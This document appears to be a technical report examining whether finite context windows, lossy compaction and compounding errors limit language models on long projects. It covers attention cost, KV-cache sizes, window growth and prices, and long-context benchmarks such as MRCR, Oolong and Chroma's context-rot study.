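# Context windows, information loss and compounding error as limits on language models without persistent memory

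## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. It processes text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, numbers that its developer sets during training and that do not change in ordinary use. New information therefore reaches the model only as text in its input, called the prompt. The length of the prompt is limited by the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process in one call, input and output combined.

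In this report, a prompt-fed model is one with fixed weights that receives all new information through its prompt. One argument is that prompt-fed models must fail at long projects, however well they reason about a single prompt. Its premises are that real work needs more information than the context window holds, that each summary made to save space loses some of it, and that mistakes accumulate. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gave a well-known version in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He asked readers to imagine a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and expects the next student to play well from the notes.

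### How a prompt-fed model works through a long task

A call to a model is a single event. Text goes in, text comes out, and the weights are the same afterwards as before. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes its interface for programmers as stateless: as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, the programmer sends the full conversation with every request. The earlier replies in that conversation need not even have come from Claude. A programmer can write a reply that the model never produced and place it in the history, and the next answer will build on it. (A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers for a few minutes at a time, which saves the resending and leaves the weights untouched.)

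Continuity across calls therefore comes from the harness, the program around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and manages its context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of OpenAI's coding tool Codex does this. The harness combines instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request into a prompt and calls the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that specifies an action, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle, the agent loop, repeats until the model outputs a plain message to the user.

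Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows this growth in a short session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A user asks for a fix to a bug that denies people access with an error after their login renews. The request is 45 tokens long, but the harness has already added 7,850 tokens of standing instructions, project notes, notes saved from earlier sessions and similar material. The table adds up Anthropic's representative token counts, assuming that the model makes one tool call at a time.

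| Call | Text added since the previous call | Tokens in the prompt | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, notes, the user's request | 7,895 | A request to read the login code |
| 2 | The login code | 10,295 | A request to read a module that the login code uses |
| 3 | The module, and a project rule for this part of the code | 11,775 | A request to read a third file |
| 4 | The third file | 13,575 | A request to read the existing tests |
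| 5 | The tests, and a project rule about tests | 15,465 | A request to search the code for one name |
| 6 | The search results | 16,065 | A diagnosis, and an edit to the login code |
| 7 | The diagnosis, the edit, a formatter's report | 17,385 | A new test |
| 8 | The new test, a formatter's report | 18,085 | A request to run the tests |
| 9 | The test results | 19,285 | A closing summary for the user |

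Including the closing summary, the history is 19,685 tokens long, about a tenth of the 200,000-token window in the example. The nine prompts total roughly 130,000 tokens because the harness sent the login code eight times. Providers can cut the cost by reusing the computation for the part of a prompt that has not changed, but the reused text still counts toward the window, as Anthropic's *Context windows* points out.

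If the user asks for something else, the new request goes on the end of those 19,685 tokens, and a day of such requests will fill the window. A prompt longer than the window produces an error and no answer. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), an account of another coding tool, describes the two ways to deal with a full window. The user can open a new conversation, which discards earlier decisions and unfinished work, or the harness can replace the long history with a shorter text and continue, which is called compaction. Some chat products use a cruder method and drop the oldest messages first. In all three cases, the next call lacks text that an earlier call had.

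### What the model knows and what it must be told

In the bug-fix session, the model's weights already held knowledge of the programming language, the meaning of the error code and the usual ways login systems break. The model had the project's login code, the project's rule about tests and the result of the test run only because the harness had put them in the prompt. Anthropic likens the context window to a working memory, distinct from the large body of text the model trained on. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* treats the weights and the window as two forms of memory with no pathway between them.

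The argument about long projects concerns only what the model must be told. A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a very simple example. If you tell a model your favourite colour, it can use that fact as long as your sentence stays in the context window. Once the sentence drops out, the model loses the fact and can't recover it from general knowledge.

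The boundary moves over time. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that AI companies were training skills into their models in advance, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Users no longer need to spell out these skills in the prompt. But a developer cannot train in advance on a customer's private files, or on a decision the customer will make next week, so some information will always have to come through the prompt.

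Patel's saxophone students illustrate a separate complaint that is easily confused with the argument from the context window. Written notes may be the wrong medium for a skill, and longer notes would not help the students much. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* makes this complaint more generally. It distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge, and denies that any set of scratchpads could replace the twenty years in which a teenager becomes an expert. The commenter with the favourite colour objected that a model that keeps recording facts in a database and using them is surely still learning. The post's author declined to argue over the label but maintained that this was still not the real thing. The argument from the context window concerns how much text there is and whether it survives, so it could succeed even if text could teach everything.

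### The argument in four premises

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. The context window is finite.
2. A long project needs more information than the window can hold, over and above what the weights contain.
3. To go on past the limit, the harness must compact the history again and again, and repeated compaction loses information.
4. Each step has some chance of going wrong, later steps build on earlier ones, and so mistakes multiply as the project gets longer.

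The conclusion is that every prompt-fed model has a project length beyond which it will almost certainly fail, and that better reasoning inside the window will not remove this limit. All four premises have some truth in them, and hardly anyone would dispute a weak version of each, but the conclusion depends on stronger versions.

The argument holds only if context windows stay small relative to the work, because a finite window that grew as fast as the work people wanted to do with it would not limit them. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking compactions, notes that an agent (a model working in a loop of this kind) can perform worse even before it reaches the maximum length. This supports the argument, since the usable window may be much smaller than the advertised one.

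VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that most complex projects do not fit in a single window. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a single coding session routinely runs to millions of tokens. Such totals can count the same text once for every call that resends it, as the 130,000 tokens of the bug fix do. More importantly, a project's total is the wrong quantity to compare with the window. Suppose step *t* of a project requires *N<sub>t</sub>* tokens of information that the weights lack, and the window holds *W*. If the harness can bring in the right material for each step and remove it afterwards, the project fits as long as every single *N<sub>t</sub>*, together with the model's own output at that step, stays within *W*, even if the sum over all steps is a thousand times larger. Defending the premise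 therefore requires showing either that some unavoidable step needs more than the window holds, or that the harness cannot reliably find the right material for each step.

The second possibility seems more serious. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about long-running work, acknowledges that it is hard to know which tokens future turns will need. Writing about agent memory, Anthropic has also said that Claude must decide what is worth remembering "before it knows what's next".

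Compaction makes this a practical problem. It almost provably loses information, because a summary of *B* bits can take at most 2<sup>*B*</sup> different forms. If there are more possible histories than that, at least two must share a summary, and nobody could tell from the summary which one took place. A second compaction then starts from what the first one left. However, the conclusion follows only if a later step needs the lost information and the loss is permanent. Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives an example of the first condition. He and Claude Code had worked out an optimization, and after a compaction the model would often undo it because the summary left out the reason for the change. Whether such a loss is permanent depends on the harness. Anthropic's system for long-running agents keeps a complete log of the session outside the window, and the model can reread parts of it. A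 harness without such a log leaves the model with only the summary.

The premise about mistakes has the simplest mathematics of the four. The step error rate, *p*, is the probability that one step goes wrong. If *p* is the same at every step, the steps are independent and no mistake is ever repaired, the chance of getting through *n* steps without a mistake is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls toward zero as *n* grows. The conclusion requires these assumptions to come close to holding in real work. In the bug-fix session, the model ran the tests after its edit. If they had failed, the next prompt would have included the failure, and the model could have acted on it. An advocate of the argument would have to show that checks like this one miss enough mistakes, and that the missed mistakes ruin the result.

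That formula also has no term for memory. A worker with perfect recall who made uncorrected mistakes at the same rate would face the same decline. The premise belongs in an argument about context windows only if lost information makes mistakes more frequent or harder to catch. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which proposes a different way to clear space, makes that connection. A language model writes the summary, so the summary can introduce mistakes, and they can't be detected from the compacted text alone because the harness has removed the passages that would have exposed them. If this happens often, the step error rate rises with each compaction, and the argument is much stronger than the formula alone suggests.

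### When a limit binds

A limit is binding on a task if relaxing it, with all else held fixed, would improve performance on that task. A speed limit is not binding on a driver stuck in traffic, for example, because raising it would not make the trip faster. Similarly, even if all of the above is right and compaction loses information on long tasks, the context window may not be the binding limit on a model's performance.

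Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) show the same thing with a language model in *You don't need long context*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real faults in public software projects. With a harness that kept the full history, the model solved 70.0% of the tasks, and the longest conversation ran to about 200,000 tokens. With a harness that discarded the conversation after every action and carried forward only a written description of the state of the work, it solved 70.2%, and no conversation exceeded about 16,000 tokens. A 16,000-token window would have been too small for the typical full history, which was twice that long, yet the longer conversations brought no improvement. The likely reason is that most of what mattered was in the project's files, where the model could read it again.

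The two harnesses differ in method as well as context length, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of length. Frequent compaction may have helped by removing clutter, offsetting the harm from the short window. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 82.4% of tasks under the one-action harness and 84.4% with its full history. That difference of ten tasks could be a small but real drop in performance, or it could be chance.

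Belcak and colleagues also describe a task on which the limit would certainly bind. An agent has a tool that tosses a coin, and it must later report the outcome of one particular toss. The outcomes follow no pattern, so a summary of fixed size must eventually lose some of them. A larger window would let the agent answer correctly for longer, but a harness that keeps every message in a searchable record removes the difficulty. Whether a limit binds thus depends on the model, the task and the harness together, not just on the length of the window.

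The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made an objection of this kind in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thought something other than a failure to learn on the job was holding AI systems back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, he thought they were "bad agents" or confused, although he allowed that learning might well be the obstacle in Patel's own podcast work. He made this judgment in mid-2025. As models become less confused, a lack of memory that made no difference before could become what limits them, which would complicate both men's arguments.

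A newer model can also make an earlier workaround unnecessary. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so its engineers added context resets to the harness. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early, and the resets were "dead weight".

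## Why the window is finite and what a longer one costs

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer relates each token to the tokens before it through a computation called attention. Attention accounts for most of the extra arithmetic and memory that a long prompt requires. The arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the memory grows in proportion to the length.

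### Attention, step by step

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them. Within a layer, attention has four steps.

1. The model multiplies each token's vector by three tables of numbers from its weights. This gives the token three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. To update token *i*, the model compares its query with the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*. The result is a score, *s<sub>ij</sub>* = *q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>* / √*d*, where *d* is the length of a key.
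3. It converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one: *a<sub>ij</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>ij</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*m*</sub> exp(*s<sub>im</sub>*).
4. It adds up the values in those shares, Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>* *v<sub>j</sub>*, and uses the sum to update token *i*.

three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) illustrates this with the phrase "river bank". The score between "bank" and "river" is high, so the new vector for "bank" takes in most of the value of "river", and later layers can distinguish it from the bank that holds an account. Each layer runs many such computations side by side, called heads, and each head has its own tables.

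Token *i* needs *i* attention scores, so a prompt of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 scores in every head of every layer. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, put this at 8.6 billion for a prompt of 128K tokens and 549 billion for one of a million. They work for Subquadratic, a startup that sells an alternative to ordinary attention, but the count follows directly from the formula. Measured times agree with it. At Subquadratic's request, the evaluation company Appen timed a standard implementation on Nvidia's B200 chips. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026) report in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel* that a prompt eight times as long took 66.55 times as long to process.

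Attention is only part of a model's computation, however. A model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights, 80 layers and 64 heads of 128 numbers each. Outside attention, each token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion, regardless of prompt length. Attention adds about 2.6 million operations for every earlier token. For a 10,000-token prompt, this adds about 9% to the other operations, so attention's quadratic growth hardly matters. At about 107,000 tokens, attention takes as many operations as everything else. At a million tokens it takes more than nine times as many, and the total is about 1.45 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

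That total gives a rough estimate of the reading delay, the time before the first word of an answer appears. Appen's counts and times imply about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At that rate, one chip would need about an hour to read the million tokens, and a hundred chips that shared the work perfectly would need just over half a minute. *The million token models*, a newsletter by aicentral, puts the delay at over two minutes for a full window. It gives no source, but the figure is plausible for ordinary attention.

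Older software had a worse problem, because it held all the scores of a layer in memory at once. For a million tokens and 64 heads, at two bytes per score, the scores take up 128 terabytes. FlashAttention, a method from 2022, computes the scores in small blocks and keeps running totals, so it never stores the full table. The results are the same, but memory use grows only in proportion to length. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, the number of operations still grows with the square of the length.

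### The memory a conversation takes up

The key and value of a token do not change when more text follows, because attention only runs backward. The model can therefore compute them once and keep them. This store is the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the whole history again for every token it writes. The size of an ordinary cache follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

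Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token stores one key and one value per head in every layer, so it takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kB. A hypothetical window of a million tokens would take about 328 GB (Llama 2's actual window was 4,096 tokens). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so one user's conversation of that length would fill more than four of them, not counting the memory needed for the model's weights.

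The Chinese company DeepSeek has reduced this figure more than 300-fold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token for a model with a million-token window, so a full window takes 890 MB. The figure can be calculated from the paper's settings. Only four of the model's 40 layers build a long-range cache of their own. Three of them store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry holds 512 numbers for attention and 128 for a search index, at four bits each. With scaling factors, an entry takes 356 bytes, so 2.5 entries take 890 bytes.

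| Model | Cache entries per token | Bytes per entry | Bytes per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | 80 | 32,768 | 2,621,440 | 2.6 TB |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 80 | 4,096 | 327,680 | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 2.5 | 356 | 890 | 890 MB |

The 890-byte figure excludes a separate cache for the most recent 128 tokens in each layer, which stays the same size however long the conversation gets. Much of the reduction is recent. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published three months earlier, reports that at a million tokens the company's two new models needed 10% and 7% of the cache of their predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. V4.1-Flash then cut the smaller of those caches to about a quarter of its size.

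### What each saving gives up

The difference between Llama 1 and Llama 2 in the table comes from shared key-value heads. Llama 1 keeps a key and a value for each of its 64 heads. Llama 2 70B still computes 64 queries, but each group of eight heads shares one key and one value. Because their queries differ, heads in the same group can still attend to different tokens.

Latent compression takes sharing further. The model stores one short vector per token, and every head derives its keys and values from it, so that vector must hold everything any head will need. This saves memory while the model writes but doesn't reduce the computation needed to read a prompt. Ramirez and colleagues stress this limitation because they want to remove that computation.

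Low precision rounds the stored numbers. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so DeepSeek attaches a scaling factor to each group of 16 numbers and used rounded numbers during training. It reports only a marginal loss, but it kept the cache for the most recent 128 tokens at eight bits because that part proved sensitive to rounding.

Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons. The simplest version uses a fixed pattern, such as the last few thousand tokens, in which case the layer cannot directly reach anything older. Newer versions choose by content. In V4.1-Flash, a small component called the indexer ranks the cache entries, and attention uses only the top 512 and the most recent tokens. The layer therefore cannot use a relevant older passage that ranks below the top 512. DeepSeek saw no systematic decline in its own evaluations, but acknowledges in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that selection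 errors may still degrade the model in untested cases.

The ranking also takes computation. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that the indexer in DeepSeek-V3.2 takes more computation than the attention it serves once a prompt passes about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as much at a million. V4.1-Flash reduces this by having one layer in the second half of the network scan the whole history and pass at most 16,384 candidates to the layers after it. According to DeepSeek, generating a token with a million tokens of context now takes only a quarter more computation than with 4,000. Because some layers still scan everything, the computation needed to read a prompt still grows with the square of its length, but with a much smaller constant.

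Recurrent models avoid this quadratic growth altogether. They update a state of fixed size as they read each token, so neither the memory nor the computation per token grows. But a fixed state cannot hold an unlimited text word for word, and these models are weak at exact recall. Developers therefore tend to mix recurrent layers with ordinary attention. The experience of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, suggests that this mixture has drawbacks too. Ramirez and colleagues report that its M1 model combined full attention with a form that needs less computation, but its successor, M2, returned to full attention throughout. The mixed versions had matched full attention on standard tests but did clearly worse on reasoning that required connecting several facts.

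Outsiders cannot easily judge how much DeepSeek's compression reduces quality. V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash in the company's tests despite its smaller cache. But it also has about twice as many weights and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, which could hide a moderate loss from the compression.

### Learning to read long inputs

Memory and arithmetic are not the only obstacles. A model also has to learn to use positions far apart, and this requires suitable training.

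Attention as described above ignores word order, except that no token can attend to later ones. Swapping two earlier tokens would leave the sum for a later token unchanged. Many models, including DeepSeek's, encode order by rotating each query and key through angles proportional to the token's position, so that the score depends on how far apart two tokens are. A model trained only on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens has not been trained on the rotations for a distance of 500,000. Developers can rescale the angles so that longer distances fall within the range covered in training. This makes some nearby positions harder to tell apart, so the model needs further training at the new length.

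Ramirez and colleagues built SubQ-1.1-Small from an existing model with a window of 262,000 tokens. They extended the window to 512,000, one million and then two million tokens, training the model on long texts between extensions. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens for the first 34 trillion tokens, then on sequences of a million for the last 11 trillion. Training at full length from the start would have taken much more compute.

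There are also few documents long enough to train on. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, more than *War and Peace*. Ramirez and colleagues used books, long documents and whole code repositories, and filled the remaining space by packing shorter documents end to end. The distant parts of a packed sequence are usually unrelated, so a model probably learns less from it about connecting them. The same team found that improving performance on long inputs frequently worsened it on short ones unless they managed both.

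### From 2,048 tokens to a million

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about three pages of text. A version of GPT-4 reached 32,000 in 2023. Anthropic offered a million tokens with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Google and OpenAI already had models with windows that large. Anthropic's larger Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, still had the company's older window of 200,000 tokens, but Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a million.

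*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for its flagship model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input and 128,000 are for output. The window is about 500 times the size of GPT-3's, or nine doublings in six years. The table compares OpenAI's prices with those Anthropic lists for several of its models.

| Model | Window, in tokens | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens |
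|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, prompts up to 272,000 tokens | 1,050,000 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, longer prompts | 1,050,000 | $20 | $75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,000,000 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,000,000 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,000,000 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200,000 | $1 | $5 |

OpenAI applies the higher rate to the whole request, so the input price rises from $2.72 for a prompt of 272,000 tokens to $5.46 for one of 273,000. The largest possible prompt costs $18.44. Neither developer lists a reading delay alongside these prices.

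The price of reused text matters more for an agent, which resends its history with every call. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached input. Over 100 calls with about 900,000 reused tokens each, those tokens would still cost $180, compared with $20 at 200,000 per call. A user may well prefer the shorter history even though the longer one fits.

Prices do not track the cost of computation closely. In March 2026, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced that the company was charging no premium for long prompts to these two models. A prompt of 900,000 tokens now costs 100 times as much as one of 9,000, although with ordinary attention the arithmetic would grow by considerably more than that. (Anthropic does not publish how its models compute attention, so the real ratio could be lower.)

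### Claims of ten and twelve million tokens

Meta advertises an input length of ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout. In *Is a Large Context Window All You Need?*, Roy, Sengupta and Pani attribute this length to the kind of position rescaling described above. The newsletter aicentral refers to independent tests in which Scout's recall got worse past one million tokens, but it doesn't identify them, so this is weak evidence either way.

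Subquadratic gives more detail about its claim of twelve million tokens. Its attention method selects tokens by content, and the company says that even the computation for this selection grows only in proportion to the text's length. The evidence at twelve million tokens is a test with 50 samples, in which the model must return one identifier hidden in a long text. Ramirez and colleagues report 98%, or 49 of 50, although a caption in the same document gives 100%. With so few samples, a score of 98% is compatible with a true rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. More importantly, finding one planted string is about the easiest long-text task for a model.

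Appen's tests, which stopped at one million tokens, support the claim about speed up to that length. When the input was eight times longer, Subquadratic's attention took 7.95 times as long, and at a million tokens it ran 56 times faster than the standard implementation. The accuracy results are less settled. Appen's brief reports 86.2% on a harder retrieval test with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. A few days earlier, *Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026) reported 83 for a research version and a third-party verified 65.9 for the production model on what appears to be the same test. Subquadratic has not disclosed how its method works, and only a handful of customers had access when The Next Web published *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*. The article quotes Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the company may have built something useful but has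 not shown that it solved the quadratic problem.

On this evidence, one-million-token windows are an established product, but claims of ten or twelve million tokens are untested beyond simple lookup.

### What sets the limit at a million

The window must be finite because any machine has finite memory and takes time to compute, but physics does not set that limit at a million tokens. An 80 GB chip that held nothing else could store V4.1-Flash's long-range cache for about 90 million tokens, but Llama 2 70B's cache for only about 244,000, so the physical limit depends heavily on the model's design. Numerical precision is also a physical constraint, but a softer one. At about eight million tokens, Ramirez and colleagues found that some quantities became too small for the 16-bit numbers they were using.

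Most of the limit seems to be economic. A provider serves many customers from the same chips, and each long conversation uses memory that could have served several short ones. DeepSeek keeps long-range caches on disk for at least 72 hours so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text when a user returns, and it describes computation, storage and data transfer together as the main obstacle to cheaper service. The cost of training on very long sequences also contributes to the limit.

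The exact numbers on the price lists are product choices. OpenAI could have started its surcharge at a length other than 272,000 tokens, and Anthropic dropped its surcharge without releasing a new model. Subquadratic, which reports results at twelve million tokens, launched its product with a one-million-token window.

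## How much of a full window a model can use

A model advertised with a million-token window should accept a prompt of that length, but it may not answer questions about the prompt well. Performance often falls as the input grows, even when the input fits the window, a decline researchers call context rot. A model's effective context length is the input length up to which it still performs a given task to a stated standard, so the figure means little without both.

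### Why finding one sentence is too easy a test

Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 customer reviews, one per line, and half of them are favourable. A user could ask:

1. Which product did the customer with the parrot buy?
2. What does the third of the eight reviews of the blue kettle say?
3. How many of the reviews are favourable?

Suppose also that the model has a 99% chance of reading any line correctly, independently of the others. The parrot question depends on one line, so the model gets it right 99% of the time. The kettle question requires the model to recognise eight lines and keep them in order, and the chance of reading all eight correctly is 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or about 92%. The count depends on all 1,000 lines, and the chance of reading every one correctly is about 1 in 23,000. Some mistakes cancel out, as when the model takes one good review for a bad one and one bad review for a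 good one. Even so, a model with the same accuracy per line gets the total exactly right only about 13% of the time.

In a "needle in a haystack" test, a researcher plants a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a model about it. The question often shares words with the planted sentence, so an ordinary word search would find the sentence too. Models have scored nearly perfectly on such tests for some time.

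Multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) is a test similar to the kettle question. The prompt is a long conversation in which the user repeats a request several times, such as asking for a poem on a given topic. The model must reproduce the reply to one of those requests, such as the fourth. The hardest version has eight identical requests. The score measures how closely the model's output matches the correct reply, averaged over many problems.

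*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests questions like the count on collections of short texts, such as reviews or text messages, each with a date and a user's name. The model isn't given the category of any text, so it has to classify them itself and then answer questions about totals, particular users or changes over time. Each text is easy to classify by itself.

Two earlier findings showed that the needle test overstated how well models use long prompts. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models made less use of material in the middle of a prompt than of material at either end. NoLiMa, a benchmark from 2025, removed the words shared by the question and the relevant text. For example, a model might have to say which character has been to Helsinki when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Scores dropped significantly, although most questions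 also required outside knowledge, such as where the museum is.

### What length does when the task stays the same

Tasks with longer prompts are usually harder too, as in the count of reviews. *Context Rot* (2025), by Chroma, a company that makes search tools for AI applications, tried to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Its researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They kept the question and the planted sentence fixed, and tried eight amounts of surrounding text and eleven positions for the sentence.

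In all the experiments, performance declined as the prompt got longer. It declined faster when the planted sentence was less similar in meaning to the question, although the better models answered the same questions well in short prompts. The position of the planted sentence made no notable difference, so the models did not neglect the middle of the prompt on this task.

Chroma also added near misses, sentences that resembled the right answer but didn't answer the question. The question was what the best writing advice from a college classmate had been, and the right answer was to write every week. One near miss gave a college professor's advice to write every day, and another gave advice from the classmate that the narrator no longer believed in. A single near miss lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the harm grew with the length of the input. The Claude models tended to respond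 that the text contained no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

Chroma has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a search tool for filling short prompts. But it published its code, and other researchers have also found a decline using a different method.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems that models can usually solve into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. In a separate run, they tested whether the model could recite the evidence and question exactly. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with a 128,000-token window, did so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens. That was about as many as without the essays, but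 its accuracy in answering the problems fell by 24.2%.

Accuracy fell most on a trivial task, in which the prompt gave the values of 50 variables and the model had to add up three of them. With about 7,000 tokens of essays between the values and the question, Llama's accuracy fell 59 points from a baseline of 96%, while its recitation score fell only 8 points. With blank space instead of essays, its accuracy still fell 48 points at 30,000 tokens.

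Larger models did much better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still got every sum right. On school mathematics problems, it lost 7 points, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6. The Claude results are hard to use because the published rows for the sums and for a programming test are identical. *Slipstream* repeats Du and colleagues' overall range, a loss of 14% to 85%, as the size of context rot in general. That range comes from five models, none newer than early 2025, and applying it to current models without new tests would be a mistake.

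Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model copies out the relevant evidence and then solves the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only the copy. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can find the evidence, but it shows that a model can be much more accurate when the same information is in a shorter prompt.

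### The scores at a million tokens

MRCR is the long-context test with the most published results for recent models. The table gives scores on its eight-request version. The scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from Opus 4.6's system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model. The card also includes the Gemini scores, which it takes from the independent site Context Arena. OpenAI reports the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The rest are second-hand, from the website All Things How, the software vendor CodingFleet, thezvi's blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 2* and AnotherWrapper's leaderboard *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m*.

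| Model | 128K–256K tokens | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | – | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | – | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | – | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | – | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | – | – | 98.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

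The scores of 78% for Opus 4.6, 74% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Opus 4.7 are from the same test at the same length, so most of the spread seems to reflect real differences between the models as their developers ran them. Opus 4.6 is sometimes listed at 76%, which is its score at maximum effort. The 78% score (78.3% before rounding) is from a run with a budget of 64,000 tokens for reasoning before the answer.

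More strangely, Opus 4.7 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. As thezvi understands it, Opus 4.6 relied on a very large reasoning budget that Opus 4.7 does not support. This may be right, but a large budget can't fully explain Opus 4.6's score, because Sonnet 4.5 had the same 64,000 tokens and scored 18.5%. CodingFleet describes the drop as a deliberate trade-off for honesty. That would make sense if Opus 4.7 declined to answer more often when unsure, but we can't tell that from the scores alone.

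Anthropic has since been phasing MRCR out of its reports, arguing that people do not use long prompts to search through many near-identical items. The argument has some merit, but Anthropic made it just after its newest model had dropped 46 points on the test. To its credit, the company published the poor score.

Some comparisons are also misleading because the scores are for different prompt lengths. LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)*, another leaderboard, lists Opus 4.6 at 0.930 without giving a length. That matches the model's maximum-effort score for 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, so comparing it with GPT-5.5's 74.0% would mix different prompt lengths. R&D World, a trade publication, describes Gemini 3 Pro's 77% as roughly in line with Opus 4.6, but Google's 77% is for 128,000 tokens. At a million tokens, Google reports 26.3%, close to Context Arena's figure. The label "1M" covers prompts from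 524,000 tokens up. Some of the longest exceed the window that Anthropic sells, so the company ran them with an internal setting. The score on just the prompts that fit was within one point of the score on all of them.

Astra's scores led Willison to suggest that OpenAI may have solved one of the long-standing problems with long prompts. That seems fair for telling similar passages apart, although OpenAI ran the test itself and reports the best result at any effort setting. Its table predates Claude Opus 5.5 and leaves the entries for Claude and Gemini models blank. A high MRCR score also doesn't guarantee success on other long-context tasks. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR in OpenAI's own tests, but Bertsch and colleagues found that it did substantially worse than the older GPT-5 on their synthetic questions.

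### Questions that depend on nearly every line

Most of the models that Bertsch and colleagues tested scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. The models had trouble mainly with picking out the relevant texts and adding them up. Accumulated mistakes in reading individual texts, as in the example of the 1,000 reviews, explained only a small part of the low scores. When the researchers printed the correct category next to each text, scores improved by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs.

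Some models reached their output limit before they could answer. A model that labels 5,000 texts one by one in its reasoning, at a dozen tokens each, needs 60,000 tokens before it can begin to count. On 256,000-token inputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro hit its output limit and returned nothing for 64% of the synthetic questions, although the inputs filled only a quarter of its window. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro was 45%. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of sampled attempts, and in about a quarter of them its reasoning included a debate over whether the task was feasible.

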